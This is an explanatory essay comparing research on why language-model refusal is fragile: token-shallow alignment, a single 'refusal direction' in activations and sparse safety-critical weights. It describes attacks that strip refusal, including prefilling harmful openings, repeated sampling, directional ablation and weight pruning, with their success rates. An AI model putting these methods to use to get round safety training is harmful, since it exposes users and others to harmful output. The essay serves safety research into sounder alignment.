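# Shallow refusal across response tokens and sparse safety in model weights: are they one weakness?

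## Three findings about where refusal is concentrated

Refusal, in the study of language models, is a response in which a model declines a request. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons and other harms. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, give a typical case. Asked for detailed instructions on how to break into someone's house, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta, produces a response that begins "I cannot fulfill your request" and goes on for 325 tokens. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.)

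Three papers from 2024 each traced refusals like this one to something small: the first few tokens of the response, a single direction in the model's internal activations, or a few percent of its weights. This makes refusal fragile, because someone who wants the burglary instructions has to disturb only that small part. It is less clear whether the three papers describe the same weakness.

### How a model learns to refuse

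Given some text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on.

Pretraining on a large body of text produces a *base model*, which can only continue text. Given the burglary request, it continues as similar texts usually do, often with instructions for the burglary. Further training turns it into an *aligned model*, which follows instructions but refuses harmful ones. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model requests paired with good responses and raise the probability of those responses. For a harmful request, the good response is a refusal.

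Preference training instead uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two responses. Developers train a separate reward model on those choices, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct methods learn from the pairs without a reward model, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

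RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which, according to *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025), lowers the risk that the model drifts into nonsense. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the aligned model gives each possible next token v the probability p(v), and the base model gives it q(v), then

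KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log [p(v) / q(v)],

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly. Take an invented case with only two possible first tokens, "I" and "Sure". If the aligned model gives them 0.98 and 0.02 and the base model 0.10 and 0.90, the divergence is about 2.16 (with natural logarithms). The same sum at the second token, the third and so on gives a profile of where in a response alignment changed the model.

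### The first words decide the rest

Once a response to the burglary request opens with "I cannot", a model can easily continue the refusal, because refusals in ordinary text seldom turn into instructions halfway through and the model learns that pattern in pretraining. Qi and colleagues found that even base models mostly stay harmless when given a refusal opening. Training can therefore get a model to refuse by changing the probabilities of the first few response tokens and leaving the later ones close to the base model's. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, but *token-shallow alignment* is more exact, since "shallow" could also describe layers or weights.

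The same paper illustrates the danger with an extreme case. Suppose a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0, but gives the rest of the answer a probability of 1 once that token is present. The whole answer then has a probability of 0, so the model passes any ordinary test. But if someone inserts the first token by hand, the model will always produce the rest of the harmful answer.

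A *prefill* fixes the opening words of a model's response, and the model continues from them. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends prefills for skipping preambles and enforcing formats such as JSON, where a developer might supply the opening bracket. Prefilling "Sure, here is" after a harmful request tests whether the model still refuses without its usual first words. A deeply aligned model, in Qi and colleagues' sense, would recover and refuse anyway.

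*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces token-shallow alignment to models' tendency to continue text consistently with what is already there. *First Token Matters* (2026) locates the weak spot at the start of the reasoning, rather than the start of the visible answer, in models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

### One direction carries the decision

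The second finding concerns what happens inside the model before it writes "I". Llama-2, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer, which processes text in a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*. Every layer adds to it twice. First, the *attention heads* add information from earlier positions, which is how the position just before the response can carry information about the word "house" several tokens back. Then a feed-forward network, or MLP, takes the vector at that position alone and adds its output. The network's hidden units are called *MLP neurons*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, so whatever makes "I" more likely than "Sure" must be in that vector by then.

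A vector with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found directions in that space that correspond to sentiment, topic and many other properties. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls refusal. They averaged the residual-stream vectors that a model produces on harmful prompts, did the same for harmless prompts, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference, r, is the *refusal direction*.

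They then intervened on it in two ways. *Directional ablation* removes from each vector x the part that lies along r and keeps everything else:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. With that part gone, chat models largely stop refusing harmful requests. Adding r to the vectors has the opposite effect, and a model will then decline even to list the health benefits of yoga. The name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does when someone removes or adds it. As Arditi and colleagues point out, it might represent something closer to "harm" or "danger".

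### Few weights are needed for it

Activations change with each prompt, while weights are numbers set during training that stay fixed afterwards. A model stores its weights in matrices, rectangular grids that turn one vector into another, and one number in such a grid is a *weight entry*. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, call these entries "neurons", which can be confusing because an MLP neuron is a hidden unit, with thousands of weight entries leading into and out of it.

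Any matrix can also be written as a sum of simple pieces, each of which produces output along a single direction. The *rank* is the smallest number of pieces needed. Wei and colleagues count 4,096 ranks per weight matrix in Llama-2-7B-Chat. A *low-rank change* adds or removes only a few pieces, so it acts along only a few directions, though it may alter every entry in the matrix.

Rank counts strong and weak pieces equally, so some researchers prefer the *stable rank*, which is the sum of the pieces' squared strengths divided by the squared strength of the strongest piece. This equals the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared largest singular value. A matrix with two pieces of strengths 10 and 1 has a rank of 2 but a stable rank of 1.01, which reflects that it acts nearly entirely along one direction.

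Refusal is hard to isolate in the weights because refusing also takes general ability. To turn down the burglary request, a model must understand that it asks for instructions, recognise that burglary is illegal and harmful, and compose a suitable reply. Removing the parts that matter most for refusals also damages those abilities. Wei and colleagues scored the weights on both refusals and general tasks, then looked for parts that mattered for refusals but not much for general tasks. Such a part is a *safety-critical region*. In two Llama-2 chat models, these regions made up about 3% of weight entries, or about 2.5% of ranks, and removing them disabled refusal but left most general ability in place.

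### What each finding measures, and who could use it

| Finding | What is concentrated | Quantity measured | Intervention | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tokens (Qi and colleagues) | The change that alignment makes to the base model's output probabilities | KL divergence between aligned and base model at each response token | Prefill with a non-refusing opening | Control over how the response begins |
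| One direction (Arditi and colleagues) | Control over whether the model refuses | Difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts | Directional ablation, or adding the direction | Reading and changing activations while the model runs, or editing its weights |
| Few weights (Wei and colleagues) | The weights that refusal needs and general ability mostly does not | Importance of each weight entry or rank for refusals and for general tasks | Setting entries to zero, or removing ranks | Editing the weights |

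Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has all the access in the last column. Customers of a hosted model can sometimes prefill responses but normally have none of the other access, and prefill is becoming less available. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude models from version 4.6 onwards return an error when a developer tries to prefill the final response. This restriction doesn't show whether the models are still token-shallow. Some attacks also target the start of the response through the prompt, by searching for a string of text that makes a compliant opening more likely.

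All three papers evaluate an intervention by how the model then responds to harmful requests, usually with the *attack success rate*, the share of those requests that the model answers instead of refusing. They score responses differently, so their rates are not strictly comparable. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each output was harmful, and called the figure a "harmfulness rate" when there was no attack. Wei and colleagues counted any response without the usual refusal phrases as a success, so gibberish would count. Arditi and colleagues used two scores, one for the absence of refusal phrases and one from a classifier that looks for harmful content.

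A low attack success rate does not make a model safe either. A model that refused every request would score zero, so *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) also counts refusals of harmless requests that look harmful. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that standard benchmarks may not cover every definition of harm. Refusal by the model is also only one part of safety. Developers control access, monitor use and guard the weights, and some run separate filters. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, for example, describes classifiers for biology and cybersecurity that can decline a request. The three findings are about refusal trained into the model itself. If that refusal failed, a filter outside the model could still block a burglary guide.

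### Three meanings of "one brittleness"

Whether the three findings are one discovery depends on what "one brittleness" means. It can mean at least three things, and each implies a different result when someone repairs one of the weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues connect the findings by presenting work on small sets of attention heads and neurons as the mechanistic extension of work on the first few tokens.

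The strongest claim is that *one mechanism* explains all three findings. On this view, a few weights write the refusal direction into the residual stream, the direction raises the probability of "I cannot", and those words determine the rest of the response. An effective repair to any one part should then affect the others. If developers train a model to recover from a bad opening, directional ablation should also become less effective, and the safety-critical region should become larger or harder to isolate.

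A weaker claim is *one cause*, meaning that separate processes have the same origin in training. Labunets (2026) argues this way about the refusal direction in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*. When nearly all the refusals in the training data start with the same words, the training updates for very different harmful requests push the activations in much the same direction, which gives refusal a low stable rank. The same repetition could plausibly explain token-shallow alignment too. If so, varying the refusals in the training data should reduce several weaknesses at once, while patching one of them after training might not help with the others.

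The weakest claim is that the weaknesses are of *one kind*, meaning that they share a lack of redundancy, though their processes and origins may differ. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, describe refusal as "fail-open". Even if a model has several features related to refusal, suppressing one is enough to make it comply, because the others do not work as backups. Their remedy is to train in several refusal directions that can each produce refusal alone. If the weaknesses are only of one kind, that remedy would protect against ablation, but prefill and weight removal would have to be dealt with separately.

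Some of these predictions are easier to test than others. Retraining a model to fix one weakness changes many weights at once, so a second weakness may improve by accident or because the repair removed a shared cause. Joint improvement is therefore only modest evidence for one mechanism. A repair that fixes one weakness and leaves another unchanged is more informative. If a model resists long harmful prefills but still gives way as easily as before when someone ablates one direction, those two weaknesses are not the same mechanism, even if they share a cause in training. The answer could also differ between pairs. For example, the direction and the weights might share a mechanism that does not explain the weakness in the first tokens.

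## Concentration in the first tokens of the response

Qi and colleagues define token-shallow alignment by comparing the aligned model's predictions with the base model's, so nobody can diagnose it by reading refusals. A token-shallow model and a deeply aligned one might write the same 325-token refusal to the burglary request. The difference would appear only if the response began with the first step of the burglary.

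### Measuring the change token by token

To measure this, Qi and colleagues needed responses that had already gone wrong. They took the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a benchmark that covers 11 kinds of misuse, and had a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo without working safeguards write a harmful answer to each. They then ran every answer through an aligned model and its base model. At each position k they computed

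KL(k) = KL( aligned(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ),

where x is the instruction, y₁…yₖ₋₁ are the tokens of the harmful answer so far, and the dot stands for every possible next token. Averaging over all the answers gives one number per position. Neither model writes anything in this test. Both only process the same harmful text.

For Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B (a small open model from Google), the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same decline in the newer Llama-3.1-8B, from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 later. So alignment also changes later predictions, but much less than early ones.

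A falling curve does not prove that refusal is weak, because aligned and base models also converge over the course of responses that have nothing to do with safety, as Lin and colleagues found in earlier work that Qi and colleagues cite. This convergence is unsurprising, since a longer stretch of shared text leaves both models less choice about the next word. The KL divergence also reflects changes in style, since a changed probability of bullet points raises it just as a changed probability of "cannot" does. When Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that are more probable under the base model than under the aligned model in harmful contexts, most were punctuation, formatting and common words.

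*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a measure more closely tied to harm. At each position of an unsafe response, it subtracts the aligned model's log-probability for the actual next token from the unaligned model's. A positive result means that alignment has made that token less likely. Between positions 20 and 100, the average was 3.3 with baseline training and 9.0 after a change in the order of training, so even the baseline suppressed harmful text well past the opening. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains a model to reason about safety, reports a KL divergence that stays high throughout its safety data but is very low on general data. The steep decline that Qi and colleagues measured must therefore be partly due to how developers had trained those models.

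### What a refusal opening does to a base model

Refusals begin in few ways. On the HEx-PHI benchmark, 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and 96.7% of responses from the chat version of Gemma-7B began with "I am unable". *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 50 harmful requests from another benchmark, and every refusal began with "I".

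The pattern also appears in two newer models, where the first token alone nearly identifies a refusal. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, asked both models open-ended questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, 99.5% of refusals began with "I", against 1.7% of other responses. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, 94.4% of refusals began with "I" or "As" (as in "As a language model"), against 0.8% of other responses.

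Qi and colleagues tested how much work such an opening can do by supplying it to base models. They tried five refusal openings on the HEx-PHI instructions, and the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama-2-7B, depending on the phrase. For Gemma-7B it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Three of the openings show the pattern:

| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B |
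|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The wording matters, since an apology can still lead into an answer, while "but I cannot" leaves little room for one. With the best opening, the base models gave harmful responses almost as rarely as their aligned versions, which did so for 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the instructions without being given an opening.

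GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and Qi and colleagues counted only the 5s as harmful, so partly useful burglary instructions could count as safe. This leniency could make the low figures too low, but it hardly explains a fall from 68.6% to 2.1% under the same scoring.

The experiment shows only that training can produce this shortcut. The evidence that it does so in practice comes from the KL measurements and from tests that remove the refusal opening.

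### What a harmful opening does to an aligned model

In the reverse experiment, Qi and colleagues prefilled the first tokens of harmful answers and let the aligned models continue. The share of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses that were harmful rose from almost zero without prefilling to 42.1% with five prefilled tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty.

Nearly three quarters of that rise came with the first five tokens, and going from twenty to forty made no clear difference. Token-shallow alignment predicts this, because little protection is left to remove once harmful tokens have replaced the opening of the response. But the aligned model kept some of its caution, or at least remained less helpful with harmful requests than its base model. Even after forty harmful tokens, 43% of its continuations did not get the top harmfulness score, and the share that did was below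 the 68.6% that the base model reached with no prefill.

An attacker can exploit this by sampling repeatedly, without writing the opening of the response. A model that starts with a refusal 98% of the time will start some other way about once in fifty attempts. Qi and colleagues sampled many responses to each request under varied settings and kept the most harmful one. By that measure, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on 54.9% of the HEx-PHI instructions.

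Models also seldom start refusing partway through a response unprompted. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan et al., 2024) tested two Llama-3 chat models on 800 queries across six kinds of attack. The 8-billion-parameter model refused within the first five tokens 478 times and later than that only twice. The 70-billion-parameter model refused within the first five tokens 441 times and later only twice. The test therefore gave no evidence that the larger model was better at stopping partway through a response.

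Bach and colleagues tried to repair the later predictions of Llama-3.1-8B without retraining it. At each step they compared the aligned model's token scores with the base model's and penalised the tokens that the base model favoured more, in proportion to the gap. With four harmful tokens prefilled, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while most scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than a point or two. This is better evidence than the KL curve alone, because Bach and colleagues changed the predictions after the opening and refusal came back. But the penalty applied at every later position, so the result doesn't show how many of those positions mattered, and changing only the first token after the prefill may have been enough.

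### Why training stops at the opening

Alignment is unintentionally concentrated in the first few tokens, partly because people put refusals at the beginning of a response. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) sampled 256 examples from a safety-training dataset and found that most of the refusals open by declining and then give a reason. A person writing demonstrations for the burglary request would not naturally write two steps of the burglary and then decline to go on, so the model gets no examples of what to do once it has started to comply.

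Yuan and colleagues call this a refusal position bias and point out a second problem. A model that has learned to refuse only at the start of a response must decide whether to refuse based on the request alone. If someone disguises a harmful request as a coding task, the harm may not be obvious until the model has written part of the answer, and the model hasn't learned to refuse at that point.

Preference training doesn't fix this, even though the model learns from its own responses rather than from examples written by people. Qi and colleagues explain that once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward model almost never gets to give one a low score. If one response in a thousand opened harmfully, ten thousand samples would contain about ten. Training could end with a very high average reward and almost no change in how the model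 behaves after a harmful opening.

The KL penalty also favors concentrating changes in the first tokens, as Gu and colleagues note. The divergence between two models over a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens, so a change at any position adds to the total. In the earlier invented case, alignment raises the probability of "I" as the first token from 0.10 to 0.98, which produces a divergence of 2.16. If "I" always leads to a refusal, "Sure" never does, and the model then continues exactly as the base model would, the later tokens add no divergence and the model refuses 98% of the time. No smaller divergence could produce that refusal rate, because any change at a later token would add to the divergence without adding a refusal.

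### Why the rest of a refusal teaches the model little

In supervised fine-tuning, the training objective includes every token of a refusal, but the tokens after the opening change the model little, even though a 325-token refusal contains more than 300 of them. Lyu, Jia and colleagues argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that this is because the base model can already predict these later tokens. Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and a token that the model already expects produces a small gradient.

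Their argument starts from an assumption about the base model, which they call autoregressive consistency. For any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which the model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. They assume this for both refusals and harmful answers. After "I cannot fulfill your request", for example, the base model predicts every following word with near certainty.

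The softmax function turns a model's raw scores for all possible tokens into probabilities. When one probability is close to 1, small changes in the scores hardly affect it. With two possible tokens, for example, the probability p of one of them changes at the rate p(1 − p) as its score changes. This rate is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

For a full vocabulary, let A be the softmax Jacobian, the matrix of the rates at which every probability changes with every score. All its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of their squares cannot exceed their plain sum, which is the trace of A. Writing ‖A‖² for the sum of the squared entries of A, and p(v) for the probability of token v, this gives

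‖A‖² ≤ trace(A) = 1 − Σ p(v)² < 1 − (1 − ε)² < 2ε.

The weights affect the probabilities only through the scores. If the scores change with the weights at a rate of at most C, the probabilities after t_c change with the weights at a rate below C√(2ε).

As a result, the later tokens contribute little to the gradient, and the early ones mainly determine how training changes the weights. Those changes also affect the later predictions only slightly, in harmful answers as well as refusals, which is why this second effect is relevant to prefilling.

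All this describes the base model before training starts, and each update could erode its certainty. The theorem of Lyu and colleagues extends the argument to K updates with step size η. Suppose the loss gradient never exceeds G, and let α be a constant that depends on C and on a bound on the curvature. If

η ≤ (√(ε + δ) − √ε) / (αKG),

then at every position after t_c the aligned model's probabilities stay within a distance δ of the base model's. The proof covers both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training.

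The condition on η limits the total distance the weights can move during training, so the theorem covers only fairly gentle training. Lyu and colleagues also assume that training succeeds at the early tokens, and prove only that it leaves the later ones largely unchanged.

A bigger problem is that real base models are much less certain than the assumption requires. Lyu and colleagues measured the next-token probabilities of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions, as predicted, but levelled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues take this as support for a "soft" version of the assumption, arguing that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would work equally well.

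That is a fair description of the text, but with ε at 0.5 the bound still rules nothing out. It limits ‖A‖² to 1, and ‖A‖² is below 1 for any set of probabilities. The limit on the later tokens' combined gradient also grows with their number, so hundreds of modest contributions could add up to a large one. An average of 0.5 may well come from a mixture of near-certain tokens and open choices, in which case the bound would still be useful for the near-certain ones. The measurements make it plausible that these models learn less from predictable tokens, but we can't tell from the theorem how much less.

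Bach and colleagues offer a competing explanation based on token position rather than predictability. They argue that later tokens depend on more context, which dilutes the gradient. Early tokens influence every token after them, so the weights that produce them also receive a signal from the loss on later tokens.

The two explanations differ on late tokens to which the base model assigns low probability, such as a sudden "I cannot" after several harmful sentences. These tokens should produce large gradients if gradient size depends on predictability, and weak ones if it depends on position. Qi and colleagues trained a model on refusals of this kind, and 256 harmful requests were enough to raise the divergence at later tokens considerably. This fits the predictability explanation better, though weak gradients repeated often enough could have the same effect.

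### What "depth" means

Lyu and colleagues found that failure can also begin late in a response, when harmful text interrupts a refusal already well under way. The rest of the response can then turn harmful. They counted any continuation without a standard refusal phrase as a failure, so some of those responses may have been harmless. But if the finding is even roughly right, distance from the start of the response is the wrong thing to measure. The word "depth" would then be misleading, because it suggests a protective layer over the first few tokens that developers could make thicker. In these cases the model began with a good refusal but lacked the ability to recover from harmful text wherever it came. Lyu and colleagues argue that training should aim at that ability directly.

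Concentration can also move to later tokens instead of disappearing. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of a request before answering. Compared with an unaligned version that also writes an assessment, the model diverges throughout the assessment, most strongly near the token that announces the decision, and the divergence then fades. Compared with the original base model, which starts answering at once, it diverges sharply from the first token and remains different throughout. Whether its alignment looks shallow therefore depends on the model chosen for comparison. The paper argues that the design removes the single weak point at the start of the response. That may be true, but divergence still peaks around the decision token, so it would be useful to know what happens if someone supplies the decision instead of the model.

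Qi and colleagues acknowledge that depth could have other dimensions, such as how well refusal survives further training. Depth could also refer to what the model recognises rather than what it does. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) looked for signs of harm in models' activations at different points in harmful answers. Harmful and harmless text remained hard to tell apart at the last token written. But when the experimenters inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, the two became easier to tell apart as the answer got longer. So when a model continues the burglary instructions, there may be more evidence of harm in its activations than there was at the start, even though it still doesn't refuse.

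## A single direction in the activations

A model may not refuse even when its activations contain evidence of harm. Arditi and colleagues looked for the part of the activations that controls refusal, searching just before the first token of the response, where refusals normally start.

### Finding the direction

Chat models receive each request inside a template, which adds a few tokens after the user's words to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. These tokens are the same for every request, but the residual stream at their positions carries information about the particular request.

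Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. For every layer l and template position i, they computed

r(l, i) = μ(l, i) − ν(l, i),

where μ(l, i) and ν(l, i) are the mean vectors for the harmful and the harmless instructions. Averaging largely cancels out the topics of individual requests, such as burglary or malware, and keeps what the harmful ones have in common. It also keeps any other consistent difference between the two sets, such as their wording, so a difference in means is only a candidate until someone tests what it does.

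Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the request, which gives 160 candidate vectors. To choose one, Arditi and colleagues used 32 more harmful instructions and 32 more harmless ones. They discarded vectors that did not induce refusal when added, and vectors whose removal noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless instructions. From the rest, they took the vector whose removal lowered refusal the most.

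They measured refusal from the first response token alone, because generating full responses for every candidate direction would have been slow. Their measure was log [p / (1 − p)], where p is the total probability of the tokens with which a model usually opens a refusal, such as "I". They therefore selected the direction for its effect on the first token, which guarantees some agreement between this finding and the finding about first tokens. They did exclude the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might work merely by encoding the word "I".

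### What removal and addition do

Directional ablation removes the part of each vector x that lies along the chosen vector r. Activation addition replaces x with x + r.

If a residual stream had only two entries, with invented values r = (2, 0) and x = (3, 4), ablating r from x would give (0, 4) and adding r to x would give (5, 4). Ablation sets the component along r to zero whatever its size, while addition moves every vector by r, the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Arditi and colleagues ablated r at every layer and token position, which also removed anything that later layers wrote along it. They added r only at the layer it came from.

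They tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Developers had aligned some with preference training and others with fine-tuning alone. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions and seldom refused any of 100 harmless ones. Ablating the direction suppressed refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

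Ablation did little damage to general ability. Llama-3-70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But ablation consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around misconceptions and conspiracy theories (by 2.3 points for Llama-3-70B). Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions come close to topics that models refuse.

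The results varied much more on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. For this test, the researchers made the change with an equivalent edit to the weights, and a classifier judged whether each response was harmful. They ran it with and without each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

| Model | Attack success rate before removal | After removal, with system prompt | After removal, without system prompt |
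|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that the content of the prompts does not fully explain the difference.

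Whatever the cause, the Llama-2 rows don't fit well with the paper's title. With its system prompt, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of the requests even though its residual stream no longer had any component along r, so something else must have prevented harmful answers to the rest. Arditi and colleagues had extracted r from prompts without a system prompt, so if the system prompt triggers refusal through a different direction, their averages could not have captured it.

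### Three claims in one phrase

"Refusal is mediated by a single direction" can mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, that only one such direction exists, or that the model computes refusal along that direction when no one intervenes. The first claim can be true even if the other two are false. A main breaker can turn off a kitchen lamp, for example, even though the lamp has its own switch and people normally use that instead.

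The experiments on 13 models mostly support sufficiency. Arditi and colleagues themselves describe their work as an existence proof that such a direction exists.

### How often one direction suffices

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many directions it takes to control refusal. They call a behaviour t-dimensionally steerable if control improves as they use more directions, up to t, and then levels off, both when they add the directions and when they ablate them. They tried one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction gave nearly all the control that five did.

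Refusals that the models were instructed to give were harder to control. When Wang and colleagues told the models to refuse everything, the models refused even to explain the difference between nuclear fission and fusion, and five directions extracted from such refusals could not reliably control them. This may be partly because they took the directions for harmful requests from the end of the prompt, before the response began, but took the directions for instructed refusals from the end of complete responses, when the refusal was already over. However, the directions for harmful requests did not fully control the instructed refusals either. So even where one direction is enough to control refusal, it may work only for refusals that safety training produced.

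Results for harmful requests also vary by model. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed a difference-in-means direction from three chat models. Refusal of held-out harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result may reflect the intervention more than the model, because the study edited a single layer. Wang and colleagues ablated one direction across many layers of the same model and found it sufficient.

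GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, is a clearer exception. Reblitz-Richardson extracted directions from three places and tested each on varied harmful requests that had played no part in the extraction:

- The direction from the end of the prompt reversed 4% of refusals.
- The direction from the last token of the model's written reasoning reversed none.
- The direction averaged over the whole reasoning removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent.

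The 88% is not evidence of control over refusal, because the model could no longer write sensible text and so wasn't complying with anything. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no single direction removes refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, but the test doesn't establish this, because a direct search might find an effective direction that averaging missed. The test does show that the standard method, which worked on 13 earlier models, failed on this one. One plausible reason is that the model reasons before answering. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal in another reasoning model depends on the written reasoning as well as the activations.

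*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared pairs of releases among newer open models after direction-based removal of refusal. Depending on the pair, the later release kept between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than the earlier one.

### Other directions that work

Wang and colleagues extracted directions with three statistical methods and found that several distinct ones controlled refusal about equally well, so more than one direction can control refusal.

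In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) did not use averages. They adjusted a vector step by step until removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing the resulting directions suppressed refusal about as well as removing the difference in means, and did 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores on average. Much of the damage from removing the difference in means therefore came from other things the averages had picked up, rather than from the loss of refusal itself.

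Wollschläger and colleagues next looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. Given N perpendicular directions b₁ … b_N, each of length 1, they define a *concept cone* as every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero.

In two dimensions, the cone is the wedge between two perpendicular arrows. The coefficients cannot be negative because a reversed direction would reduce refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues trained the arrows so that directions throughout the wedge would control refusal, then tested 256 random directions from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became worse at controlling refusal as its dimension grew, especially in smaller models.

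One possible objection is that the cone reflects only one true direction, since any vector partly aligned with that direction would have some effect. This objection is fair for addition, because if two directions are at an angle θ, adding a vector of length a along one moves the activations by a · cos θ along the other.

The ablation results are harder to explain with a single true direction. If θ is the angle between two directions, ablating one from a vector that points along the other leaves 1 − cos²θ of the vector's original component along that other direction. For five perpendicular directions, the values of cos²θ with any given direction add up to at most 1, so at least one of the five has a value of 0.2 or less. Ablating that one would leave at least 80% of the component along the supposed true direction. Yet in the better cones, ablation worked for all the directions sampled.

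However, this calculation covers only one layer, and later layers can undo its result. Wollschläger and colleagues separately ablated the difference-in-means direction and a direction exactly perpendicular to it. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers, so perpendicular directions can be parts of the same process.

For this reason they set a stricter test, *representational independence*. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations (the cosine of the angle between them) unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that were approximately independent of the difference in means and of one another, and each suppressed refusal far better than a random direction. The directions became less effective as they added more, so the number of useful ones may be limited. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several independent directions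 together worked better than ablating one, and ablating four worked better than ablating the difference in means. Combining differences in means from several layers did not produce a similar improvement.

That is good evidence against the claim that only one direction exists, at least in these models. The method may even miss some directions, because Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction towards the same target responses, which they had generated by intervening on the difference in means. They acknowledge that this could hide more distinct mechanisms.

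### Different refusals, different directions

Models also decline requests for reasons that have little to do with harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference in means for each of 11 categories of request. Some covered harmful requests, such as those for hate speech or help with crime. Others covered requests that were incomplete, asked for something the model can't do, or treated it as a human being. One covered harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

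In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Safety categories tended to cluster together, separately from refusals due to missing information or ability.

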